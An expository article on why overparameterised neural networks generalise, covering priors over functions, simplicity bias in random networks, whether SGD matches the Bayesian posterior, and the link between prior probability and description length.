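# Why neural networks generalise: Bayesian priors over parameters and the minimum-description-length view

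## The puzzle of generalisation and the terms needed to discuss it

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives the right outputs on a collection of examples, such as labelled photographs. A network generalises if it also gives the right outputs on examples not used in training. Modern networks usually do, although most are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways, including ways that fail on all other examples. Researchers have asked for decades why training so regularly finds a way that generalises. One family of answers draws on probability and data compression. It holds that random weights already tend to produce simple functions, that training selects among the functions that fit the data roughly according to that tendency, and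 that the functions random weights produce often take few bits to describe.

### Counting the functions that fit

CIFAR-10, a standard test-bed for image recognition, holds 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Researchers usually train a network on 50,000 of them and test it on the other 10,000. If we ignore how the network works inside, we can describe it as a function that gives each photograph a label. There are 10^60,000 such functions, and 10^10,000 of them fit the training data perfectly, because the 10,000 test labels can still take any value. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. With C classes and |T| test inputs, C^|T| functions have zero training error, and only one of them gets every test label right.

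Almost all of these labellings are useless. One drawn at random has a one in ten chance of getting each test photograph right, so it scores about 1,000 out of 10,000, give or take 30. More than 10^7,700 labellings get at least half of the test photographs right, but they make up less than one in 10^2,200 of the labellings that fit the training photographs. A good image network from the mid-2010s, trained on the same 50,000 photographs, got more than 8,500 of the test photographs right.

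Mingard and colleagues compared neural networks with a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the functions that fit the training data. To make the comparison feasible, they used functions of seven yes-or-no variables, which allow 128 different inputs, and trained on 64 of these and tested on the other 64. That leaves 2^64 functions that fit, about 2 × 10^19. The random learner did no better than guessing on the test half. Networks trained on the same data beat it on simple targets and did poorly on very complex ones. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence by itself about the other inputs. The network, the training method or both must favour some of the fitting functions over others, and this preference is usually called inductive bias.

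### Why limits on capacity do not solve it

The traditional remedy is to rule out most functions in advance. A classifier that can only separate two classes with a straight line cannot produce most labellings of a large data set, so if it fits one, the pattern is probably real. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorem behind this intuition in terms of capacity, which measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. With two labels, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A large enough sample guarantees that training error is close to true error for every function in the class at once, whatever distribution the data come from, if and only if the capacity is finite. The guarantee is tighter when the capacity is smaller.

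In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that practical networks are far from small in this sense. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million weights (some 33 per training image) reached 100 per cent training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent, which is chance level, after training on the random ones. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images and a thousand classes, training accuracy on random labels was still 95.2 per cent, without any tuning for the purpose.

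The two CIFAR-10 runs differed only in their labels. A guarantee that depends only on the class of functions must hold for both runs, so it must allow for the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy that random labels produce. This makes it too loose to be useful for the true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

There are two possible ways to rescue the capacity argument, but both face objections. The devices that practitioners add to discourage complex solutions, such as a penalty on large weights, might shrink the class to a manageable size. However, a network without them reached 85.75 per cent, and adding a weight penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised this only to 89.05. Alternatively, the training method may reach only a small part of what the network could express. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that a small reachable class would have failed to fit the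 random labels, which the networks did fit.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this behaviour is not a mystery. He points out that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that places a probability distribution directly on functions, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. He argues that decades-old theory covers such cases if one uses bounds that weight functions by their prior probability, rather than bounds that depend on the size of the function class. This seems right, and it removes the apparent conflict with theory, but it leaves open what prior weighting a neural network places on functions and where that weighting comes from.

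### Priors and posteriors over functions

A network's "function" here means its input-output behaviour, and in experiments usually just its labels on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function that the network then computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) put this map at the centre of their account in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*.

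Now draw the weights at random, typically each from a bell curve, as one would before training starts. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network then computes f:

P(f) = ∫ I(θ, f) P_par(θ) dθ

Here P_par is the distribution of the weights, and I(θ, f) equals 1 if the weights θ give the function f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is in effect the share of weight space that gives f. Weights drawn uniformly can therefore give some functions far more often than others, so the learner that picks uniformly among 2^64 functions is a poor model of a randomly drawn network.

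Training data S enter through the likelihood P(S|f). In the simplest version, which most of this literature uses, the likelihood is 1 if f gets every training label right and 0 if it misses any. Adding up P(f) over all the functions that fit gives the marginal likelihood, P(S), the probability that a randomly drawn network fits the training set. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of f among randomly drawn networks that fit:

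P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

As a toy case, suppose there are only two inputs, A and B, and two labels, 0 and 1, so that four functions are possible. The training set contains one example, in which A has the label 0.

| Labels of A and B | Prior | Fits the example? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.48 | yes | 0.80 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.12 | yes | 0.20 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 | no | 0 |

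The marginal likelihood is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60, and dividing the surviving priors by 0.60 gives the posterior. The function with labels 0 and 0 is four times as probable as the function with labels 0 and 1, both before and after the example is seen. The same holds for any two functions f and g that fit the data. Both have likelihood 1 and P(S) is the same for both, so P_B(f|S) / P_B(g|S) = P(f) / P(g). Data of this kind rule out some functions without changing the order of the rest. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* that all the variation in the posterior among fitting functions comes from the prior.

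If the four functions had started with equal probability, the labels 0 and 1 would have been equally likely for B after the example about A. With the uneven prior, the label 0 has a probability of 80 per cent. This improves the prediction if B's true label is 0 and worsens it if the label is 1, but the calculation cannot determine which label is true.

The Bayesian posterior here describes the weights that guess and check would produce. This mechanical procedure draws random weights, discards them unless the network fits the training data, and repeats. No one has to hold or update beliefs, although the word "Bayesian" can suggest otherwise. Guess and check would take far too long for data sets of realistic size, so people train networks by other methods.

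### Gradient descent, complexity and description length

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, starts from random weights, measures the error on a small batch of training examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with new batches until the training error is zero or close to it. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that a run of SGD that fits the training set S ends at the function f. One can think of it as the size of f's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training leads to f.

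The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a list of 128 labels that alternates between 0 and 1, but no program much shorter than the list itself can produce a typical random list. No algorithm can compute this quantity in general, so experiments use stand-ins, such as measures based on file-compression methods.

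Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an object using a code that the sender and receiver have agreed on beforehand. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, it can usually be measured, for example as the size of a stored model file. It depends on the code, and a code that gives some functions short descriptions has to give others long ones.

### The explanation as four claims

With these terms in hand, the explanation divides into claims that could fail separately:

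1. Random weights favour simple functions: P(f) varies by many orders of magnitude, and the functions with high P(f) have low complexity.
2. Training samples from what fits: SGD ends at a function with roughly its posterior probability, so that P_SGD(f|S) ≈ P_B(f|S).
3. Real targets are simple: the rules behind actual data, such as which photographs show cats, have enough structure to be among the functions that the prior favours.
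4. Probability and compressibility measure the same thing: a function with prior probability P(f) takes about −log₂ P(f) bits to transmit under a code built from the prior.

The argument from random weights to good test scores depends on three claims: random networks tend to compute simple functions, SGD agrees with the posterior, and the target functions are simple. Without the second claim, we could infer little about trained networks from the prior, however strongly it favoured simple functions. The link between probability and code length is mathematical and adds nothing to the mechanism. It translates statements about volumes of weight space into statements about message lengths, which the minimum-description-length approach uses to choose the model that allows the shortest message. Whether a function with a short description under the network's own code is also simple by any other standard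 is an empirical question, which belongs to the claim about random networks.

Valle Pérez and colleagues offered evidence for the bias of random networks in 2018, but they only assumed that training with SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly, and they described this assumption as informal. Mingard and colleagues made it the main question of their 2020 paper.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different kind of objection, arguing that explanations based on the simplicity of targets rely on the reputation of Occam's razor. A theorem in classical theory links the capacity of a function class to generalisation, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which also depends on the language chosen to describe it. The claim that simpler functions generalise better is therefore a substantive assumption about the world or about how people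 assemble data sets. The toy case supports this point, since the prior's preference for label 0 helps only if B's label is 0. However, this is an objection to leaving the assumption unstated, and the later Oxford work states it, naming both structured data and the network's bias as causes of success.

A related idea, the volume hypothesis, holds that among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats this as a consequence of simplicity bias. If simple functions occupy most of the volume and the target is simple, solutions that generalise well will fill most of it. The hypothesis concerns only volume, so it could be true even if SGD did not sample solutions in proportion to their volume.

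### The rival view, and where the account came from

The main alternative view is that the inductive bias comes from the training method. In *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin write that training algorithms appear to induce a bias that selects among the models that fit the data. The clearest example is a linear model with more weights than data points, which has infinitely many perfect fits. Zhang and colleagues observed that SGD always finds one with small weights. When SGD starts from zero, it changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, and the only perfect fit of that form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. In *Deep lifts* (2026), Madhow and Wang list similar later results for other models and loss functions, in which gradient methods select solutions that leave the widest margin between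 classes or that lie in flat regions of the loss. They doubt that the optimiser needs to select solutions in this way, because networks generalise under many different optimisers and loss functions.

The two views make different predictions about how P_SGD(f|S) compares with the guess-and-check posterior. The two distributions should differ substantially if SGD supplies most of the bias, and be broadly alike if the prior does. Both views can be partly right. Mingard and colleagues (2025) separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalises well. They offer the prior, together with structured data, as an answer only to the first question, so details of training may still add several points of test accuracy.

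Researchers at the University of Oxford, including the physicist Ard Louis, developed this account. Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed it in a 2018 paper. A 2019 paper, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards boolean functions with low entropy*, examined untrained networks more closely, and the comparison of SGD with the posterior followed in 2020 and appeared in a journal in 2021. Joar Skalse, a co-author of that comparison, then wrote about the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. He thought it was relevant there because one cannot predict how a network will behave in new situations without understanding its inductive bias. Commenters argued at length, often about whether the experiments left room for a contribution from SGD. Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was still no consensus on why overparameterised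 networks work so well.

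## Why random weights mostly produce simple functions

Many weight settings compute the same function, and random weights favour some functions because, in practice, the settings are shared very unequally among functions. Functions that need only loose conditions on the weights occupy large regions of weight space, while those that need many weights to stand in precise relations to one another occupy tiny regions. Random weights usually land in a large region, and the functions with large regions tend to be simple.

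### Three weights worked by hand

A perceptron is a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a threshold of zero, it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0. Suppose each input can be 0 or 1, and we draw both weights independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

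The input 00 always gives a sum of zero, so its label is 0. The input 01 gets the label 1 if w₂ is positive, and 10 gets it if w₁ is positive. The input 11 gets the label 1 if w₁ + w₂ is positive, so when the weights have opposite signs, the one with the larger absolute value determines the label. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and all four inputs get the label 0. The other cases follow in the same way and give the rest of the perceptron column in the table.

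Adding a hidden unit passes the weighted sum through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies the result by a third random weight, v, and outputs 1 if the product is positive. When v is negative, which happens half the time, the product is never positive, so every input gets the label 0 whatever w₁ and w₂ are. When v is positive, the network behaves exactly like the perceptron.

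| Labels of 00, 01, 10, 11 | Rule | Perceptron | With the hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | always 0 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 if either input is 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | copy x₁ | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | copy x₂ | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | x₁ but not x₂ | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | x₂ but not x₁ | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The third weight, v, adds no new functions, but it makes the most probable function ten times as likely as the least probable, up from twice, because half of the values of v make the other two weights irrelevant. Larger networks have many more ways for weights to become irrelevant, and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* attributes the exponentially small prior mass of complex functions to this kind of redundancy.

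Although copying x₁ is simple by most standards, the table shows that it is no more probable than "x₁ but not x₂". The toy network's clearest bias is towards functions that give most inputs the same label.

### A theorem about lopsided functions

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that the pattern in the perceptron column holds for any number of inputs. A Boolean function labels each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n yes-or-no inputs as 0 or 1. Let t be the number of combinations labelled 1. For a perceptron with a threshold of zero, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ.

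The proof works by drawing the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. If the sizes are 3 and 1, the weights (3, 1) give the label 1 to three input combinations, (3, −1) to two, (−3, 1) to one and (−3, −1) to none. Each value of t occurs exactly once, and the four sign patterns are equally likely, so the values of t are equally likely too. The same is true for any number of weights of almost any sizes, so the theorem requires only that flipping the sign of a weight leaves the distribution unchanged, not that the weights follow a bell curve.

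The bias arises because the same probability is divided among different numbers of functions. With five inputs, t = 0 and t = 16 each have probability 1/32. Only one function has t = 0, so it has the full 1/32. The perceptron can compute 370 functions with t = 16, so their average probability is 1 in 11,840. In the paper's terms, the perceptron is biased towards functions with low entropy, defined as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of input combinations labelled 1. Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

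Low entropy guarantees a kind of simplicity, since a function with few 1s (or few 0s) has a short logical formula that lists the exceptions. However, many simple functions have high entropy, and practical data sets are often balanced between classes, so a preference for lopsided labels would do little to help a network tell cats from dogs. The bias among functions with the same t is what matters for such data. The 2019 paper supports this bias with calculations and samples, but it offers only intuitive arguments, not a general theorem. With five inputs, the function that copies one input has an even split (t = 16). If the weights come from a uniform distribution, its probability is 1 in 3,840, about three times the average for functions with that t. If they come from a bell curve, its probability is about ten times the average. In a sample of seven-input perceptrons, the seven most frequent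 functions with an even split were the seven that copy an input.

Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy and usually lowers it. This holds for any set of inputs, provided that the random thresholds are either absent or widely enough spread. In very deep networks the bias can become too strong, with the two constant functions taking nearly all of the probability, about half each. These are the simplest possible functions, but they can't separate two classes. The paper reports one exception. A perceptron with a threshold of zero always splits the inputs evenly if they are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, because opposite inputs get opposite labels. Adding a few ReLU layers restores the usual bias.

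### The Boolean experiment of 2018

The evidence for individual functions of deeper networks comes from sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one output. A function of seven such inputs can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and the network could express almost all of them. They repeatedly drew random weights, recorded the string that the network produced and counted how often each string came up.

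In a sample of 10^10 random draws of the weights, the probability of the r-th most common function closely followed the formula 1/(r ln N), where N is 2^128. The formula has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent, whereas 2^128 equally likely functions would each have a probability of 3 × 10^-39. Drawing the weights from other distributions changed the curve very little. The paper concludes that P(f) spans about 39 orders of magnitude, but this extends the formula far beyond the data. A sample of 10^10 is too small to measure a probability of 10^-30, so most of the range remains unobserved.

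To compare probability with complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10^8 draws and measured each string by its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which derives from a file-compression method. The algorithm cuts the string into successive pieces, each the shortest that has not appeared before, and counts them. A repetitive string yields few pieces. The complexity is the average of the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7. On a plot of log probability against complexity, the points lay below a descending line, so no complex function was common, though some simple ones were rare. The plot left out functions that came up only once, since one appearance in 10^8 draws is too few to estimate their probability reliably.

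They also tested a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They could not count frequencies, because with 2^1000 possible labellings, none would come up twice. Instead they took labellings from 250 random networks and calculated their probabilities using a neural network Gaussian process, the exact distribution over functions for a random network with infinitely wide layers. More probable labellings were again less complex. This is weaker evidence than the small experiment, since it rests on few points and approximate probabilities.

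### The upper bound

The descending line in the plot comes from a general result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had published for maps from inputs to outputs, starting from the coding theorem, which links probability to program length. For a network it reads:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is a computable stand-in for the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The constants a and b depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on f. Every additional 1/a bits of complexity halve the bound, and b raises or lowers the whole bound. The 2019 paper roughly estimates a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can express, divided by the highest complexity among them. For the seven-input network the logarithm is 128, so a is close to 1 if the most complex functions measure about 128 bits.

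Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for the bound:

- The map from weights to functions must itself have a short description. It does, because "fill in these weights and evaluate the network on every input" is a short recipe, while a typical function of n inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down.
- There must be far more weight settings than functions.
- The number of possible functions must be large.
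- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to any practical measure.

They consider the condition on pseudorandom outputs the least understood, and their main evidence for it is that no function in their sample was both common and complex. Mingard and colleagues add in the 2019 paper that the bound is rigorous only when it uses the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only for functions where that complexity is large. The evidence that computable substitutes work is empirical.

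The bound also doesn't show that there is any bias. Louis (2025) points out in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* that it still holds if every function has the same probability. It implies only that if a map is strongly biased, the bias cannot be towards complex functions. The claim that networks are biased therefore depends on the perceptron theorem and the sampling experiments. And because the bound is only an upper limit, it allows a simple function to be very improbable.

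### Weakening the bias on purpose

The bias was present in all of this early work, so a sceptic could attribute the networks' good generalisation to some other property. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues addressed this objection by varying the strength of the bias. They replaced ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, and drew the weights from bell curves with a standard deviation σ between 1 and 8. With small weights, a deep tanh network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. With large weights, it is in a chaotic regime, where tiny differences between inputs grow until the outputs are unrelated.

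The networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. In samples of 10^8 draws, the prior at σ = 1 resembled that of a ReLU network, and it became flatter as σ rose. Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ = 8, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function.

This was still too weak to make simple functions common, because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The σ = 1 networks came close to this. If the probability instead falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so a level 100 bits higher gets 2^20, or about a million, times as much probability. The σ = 8 networks behaved like this and almost always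 computed complex functions. Even a simple function that was 10^25 times as likely as the average function, which has a probability of 3 × 10^-39, had a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14.

Mingard and colleagues compared both kinds of network with the random learner, using 64 training inputs, 64 test inputs and 1,000 random starts for each target function. They used a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples the network does worst on, and stopped when the training error reached zero. On simple targets, the σ = 1 networks made far fewer test errors. Their most common solution was typically simpler than the target, whereas the σ = 8 networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. The σ = 1 networks' advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

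In another test they trained on 100 combinations and discarded every solution above a complexity limit. A limit below the target's complexity usually made a perfect fit impossible, and a limit equal to it gave the lowest error. As they raised the limit further, the random learner's error grew in proportion. The error of the σ = 1 networks hardly changed, because these networks rarely produced the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 runs, the σ = 1 networks produced no solutions with a complexity above about 70, while the σ = 8 networks produced none below about 70.

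Larger initial weights change more than the prior. They also change where SGD starts and how it moves, so worse test scores do not by themselves convict the prior. The strongest part of the study is therefore a prediction that uses no information about SGD. A function that gets a fraction ε of all labels wrong fits m random training examples with a probability of (1 − ε)^m. If it is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, for example, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 examples. Bayes' rule then gives, for each level of complexity:

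P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m

P(K) is the prior probability of complexity level K, measured on random networks, and depends only on the network. For (1 − ε_K)^m, Mingard and colleagues averaged over the five most accurate functions at that level. This factor depends only on the data and peaks near the complexity of the target, more sharply for larger training sets.

They compared the product with the complexities that 1,000 trained networks reached, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The product reproduced the main features for both values of σ, including the shift of the σ = 8 networks towards complex functions. Using one function or fifty per level instead of five made little difference. With a squared-error loss, they could calculate the posterior exactly using a Gaussian process, and this posterior also closely matched the trained networks. This is good evidence that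 the prior causes the difference between the two kinds of network. However, it concerns only how probability spreads over levels of complexity. A trained network could match the prediction and still favour different functions within a level.

The evidence from images is less direct. In networks with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set or 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, test error rose with σ and with depth, both of which push a tanh network further into chaos. When Mingard and colleagues mislabelled 25 or 50 per cent of the digits, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more biased networks shrank, as it had for Boolean functions. These systems were too large for the prediction from prior and likelihood. The researchers also did not manage to make the bias much stronger than usual, so they tested only the effect of weakening it.

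### Activation functions and other components

The activation function, a nonlinear step such as ReLU or tanh, clearly affects the prior. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) examined this more widely in *Neural Redshift*. They drew random weights for many small network designs with two numerical inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. Designs biased towards simple functions produce smooth images, while those biased towards complex functions produce something like static.

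Nearly all random ReLU networks gave smooth images, however deep they were and however large their weights. Variants such as GELU, a rounded form of ReLU, came close. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activations, complexity rose dramatically with depth and weight size. Three other components had clear effects:

- Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard size, removed the effect of weight size.
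- Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth.
- Multiplying internal values with one another raised complexity, even with ReLU.

Layer width made no difference, which is consistent with the view that adding parameters lets a network express more functions without changing which ones it tends to express.

Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias is a property of popular designs, not of neural networks in general. As a counterexample, they built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency in its output. With random weights, it produced white noise. SGD could fit it to training data, but it was useless on new inputs.

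Teney and colleagues also found tasks on which the usual bias towards simple functions does harm. In one, the network had to add several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4 fell in the lower half of its range. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum increases. ReLU networks could fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three after the researchers tuned a scaling factor that raises the complexity that a network is biased towards. Faster alternation needed a larger factor.

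Another experiment, by Teney and colleagues, bears on the doubt about starting points in the 2025 study. They started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and training did not end at complex solutions. They infer that the architecture shapes both the random network and the trained one, and that the starting function's complexity does not itself cause the complexity of the result. They tested mostly small designs, and their results come from simulations without a supporting theory.

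### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine components that raise complexity with others that lower it. Attention, which lets each position in a text draw on the others, can raise it by multiplying internal values, while layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. To find the net effect, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, random weights and prompted it with one random token (a word or part of a word). They then generated 100 tokens, always taking the most probable next one. Across 1,000 such networks, the sequences had low Lempel-Ziv complexity on average, which confirmed an earlier observation by Goldblum and colleagues. Replacing GPT-2's GELU activations with ReLU lowered the complexity further, while tanh or sine raised it. These results match those for simpler networks, but the test is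 narrower than the Boolean experiment because it records one output sequence for each weight setting rather than the labels for every possible input.

Later work adds little about random transformers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) confirms that activation functions matter in simple networks. It also suggests that a transformer's first layer, which gives each token its own trainable vector, can apply an arbitrarily complex mapping before the remaining layers process the result with their usual bias. This might explain why transformers are so flexible, but the paper poses this as a question.

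Most of the other findings concern trained models. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which transformers had a stronger bias towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of sequence network. It also cites work by Hahn and Rofin on functions whose output changes when almost any single input changes. Transformers struggle to learn these functions because the solutions are sharp, meaning that a small change in the weights ruins them. This is expected if such functions occupy little of weight space. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), the simplicity bias of transformers is so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets that transformers fail to learn from. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work that finds structural biases in randomly initialised transformers, but notes that these results do not settle whether the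 initial preference survives training.

### Where measures of simplicity disagree

Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their plot with four other measures: entropy, the length of the shortest logical formula they could find, the critical sample ratio and generalisation complexity. The critical sample ratio is the share of inputs that have a near neighbour with a different label. Generalisation complexity counts how often changing one or two inputs changes the label. All four correlated with probability and with one another, but they can differ sharply on individual functions, as three functions of seven inputs show.

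| Function | Entropy | Critical sample ratio | Share of single-input changes that alter the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy the last input | 1 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three have very short programs, so their Kolmogorov complexity is low. Entropy and the critical sample ratio give copying an input the same score as the odd-or-even rule, known as parity, and only the last column separates them. Yet copying was among the most frequent even-split functions in the perceptron samples, whereas parity is a standard example of a function that is hard for ordinary networks to learn, as are the remainder tasks of Teney and colleagues. So among functions with short programs, random networks favour those that are insensitive to small changes in the input, at least with the common activation functions. This is consistent with the upper bound,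 which allows simple functions to be rare.

Entropy alone does not predict generalisation well. When Valle Pérez and colleagues used only targets split evenly between the two outputs, which all have the same entropy, test error still varied considerably and rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity. Lempel-Ziv complexity is also imperfect, since it depends on the order in which the inputs are listed and it classes the digits of π as random. Networks generalised on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score, which suggests that they can exploit regularities that the measure does not capture.

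Teney and colleagues compared Lempel-Ziv complexity with two measures of how quickly a function oscillates, one based on sine waves and one on polynomials. The three measures agreed closely on random networks. But different activation functions produced visibly different patterns at the same complexity score, and some failed on the remainder tasks however carefully the researchers tuned the complexity.

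For trained networks, the choice of complexity measure can even reverse the conclusion about whether simpler networks generalise better. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures complexity by the degree of polynomial needed to follow a network's output along a straight line between two data points. Across 27 configurations of an 18-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, this score had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, while the size of the weights, another common complexity measure, correlated negatively with the gap. For a larger image model that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, the polynomial score still rose with the gap, but the sharpness of the solution fell as the gap grew.

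## How compressibility relates to log probability

Measures of simplicity give different results partly because each one uses a different language to describe functions. A random network's prior over functions defines one such language, a code in which the length of a function's description depends only on its probability. Much of the debate over whether networks favour functions with short programs concerns how this code relates to ordinary programming languages.

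### From probability to code length

Suppose a sender wants to tell a receiver which function a network computes, using only zeros and ones. They agree beforehand on a code word for each function, and no word may be the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a word ends. This rule limits how many short words they can use. Choosing the word 0, for example, rules out every other word that starts with 0, which is half of the possible words. In general, a word of L bits uses up a share 2^(−L) of the possible words, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1.

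The average message is shortest if each function's share equals its probability p. Then 2^(−L) = p, so

L = −log₂ p

An outcome with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. The formula usually gives a fractional number of bits, while a single code word must have a whole number, but this hardly matters for long messages. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) cites Shannon's standard result that if the sender and receiver agree on the probabilities, they can encode a whole sequence of labels using at most one bit more than the sum of the −log₂ p terms.

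The toy case from the first section, with two inputs A and B, gives these lengths:

| Labels of A and B | Prior | −log₂ of the prior | Code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.48 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 10 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.12 | 3.06 | 110 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 111 |

With these codewords, the average message is 1.74 bits long, compared with 2 bits if every function had a two-bit codeword. The theoretical minimum is 1.73 bits.

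Now suppose the receiver learns from the training example that A has the label 0. The two remaining functions have posteriors of 0.80 and 0.20, so they cost 0.32 and 2.32 bits. Both are 0.74 bits cheaper than before, and 0.74 is −log₂ of 0.60, the marginal likelihood. The same holds for every function that fits a training set S, because P(f) = P(S) × P_B(f|S):

−log₂ P(f) = −log₂ P(S) − log₂ P_B(f|S)

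A function's description length therefore divides into the bits that specify the training labels and the bits that specify its behaviour on all other inputs.

The differences between functions are much larger at the scale of real experiments. When Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior, they identified a trained network by its labels on a set of test images. With 100 test images and two possible labels, there are 2^100 labellings, so their average posterior probability is 2^(−100). A labelling with that probability takes 100 bits to encode, the same as writing out the labels one by one. A labelling that holds 5 per cent of the posterior takes −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits. At most 20 labellings can have codes that short. For any network, fewer than one labelling in a thousand can take under 90 bits, because there are not enough short code words.

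This scarcity affects every code, including programming languages. Blier and Ollivier use it to show that random labels are incompressible. Writing out 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and the chance that any program on a given computer saves more than 21 bits is below one in a million. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to fit random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly therefore cannot have compressed those labels. Any description of the trained weights that lets a receiver recover the labels must be about as long as the labels.

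### Turning a common function into a short program

The coding theorem connects this code to Kolmogorov complexity. For a proof, Skalse, in *All of Joar Skalse's Comments + Replies*, points to a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. For a network whose weights can take only finitely many values, all equally likely, the argument amounts to a recipe for writing a program that outputs a function f:

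1. Describe the parameter-function map m, which includes the layers, the allowed weight values and the list of inputs. This takes K(m) bits.
2. Go through every setting of the weights, work out the function that each one gives, and count how often each function occurs. The counts give P(f).
3. Build an optimal code from these probabilities by a fixed rule.
4. Add the code word for f, which takes about −log₂ P(f) bits, and look it up in the code.

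The length of this program sets an upper limit on the length of the shortest one:

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(m) + c

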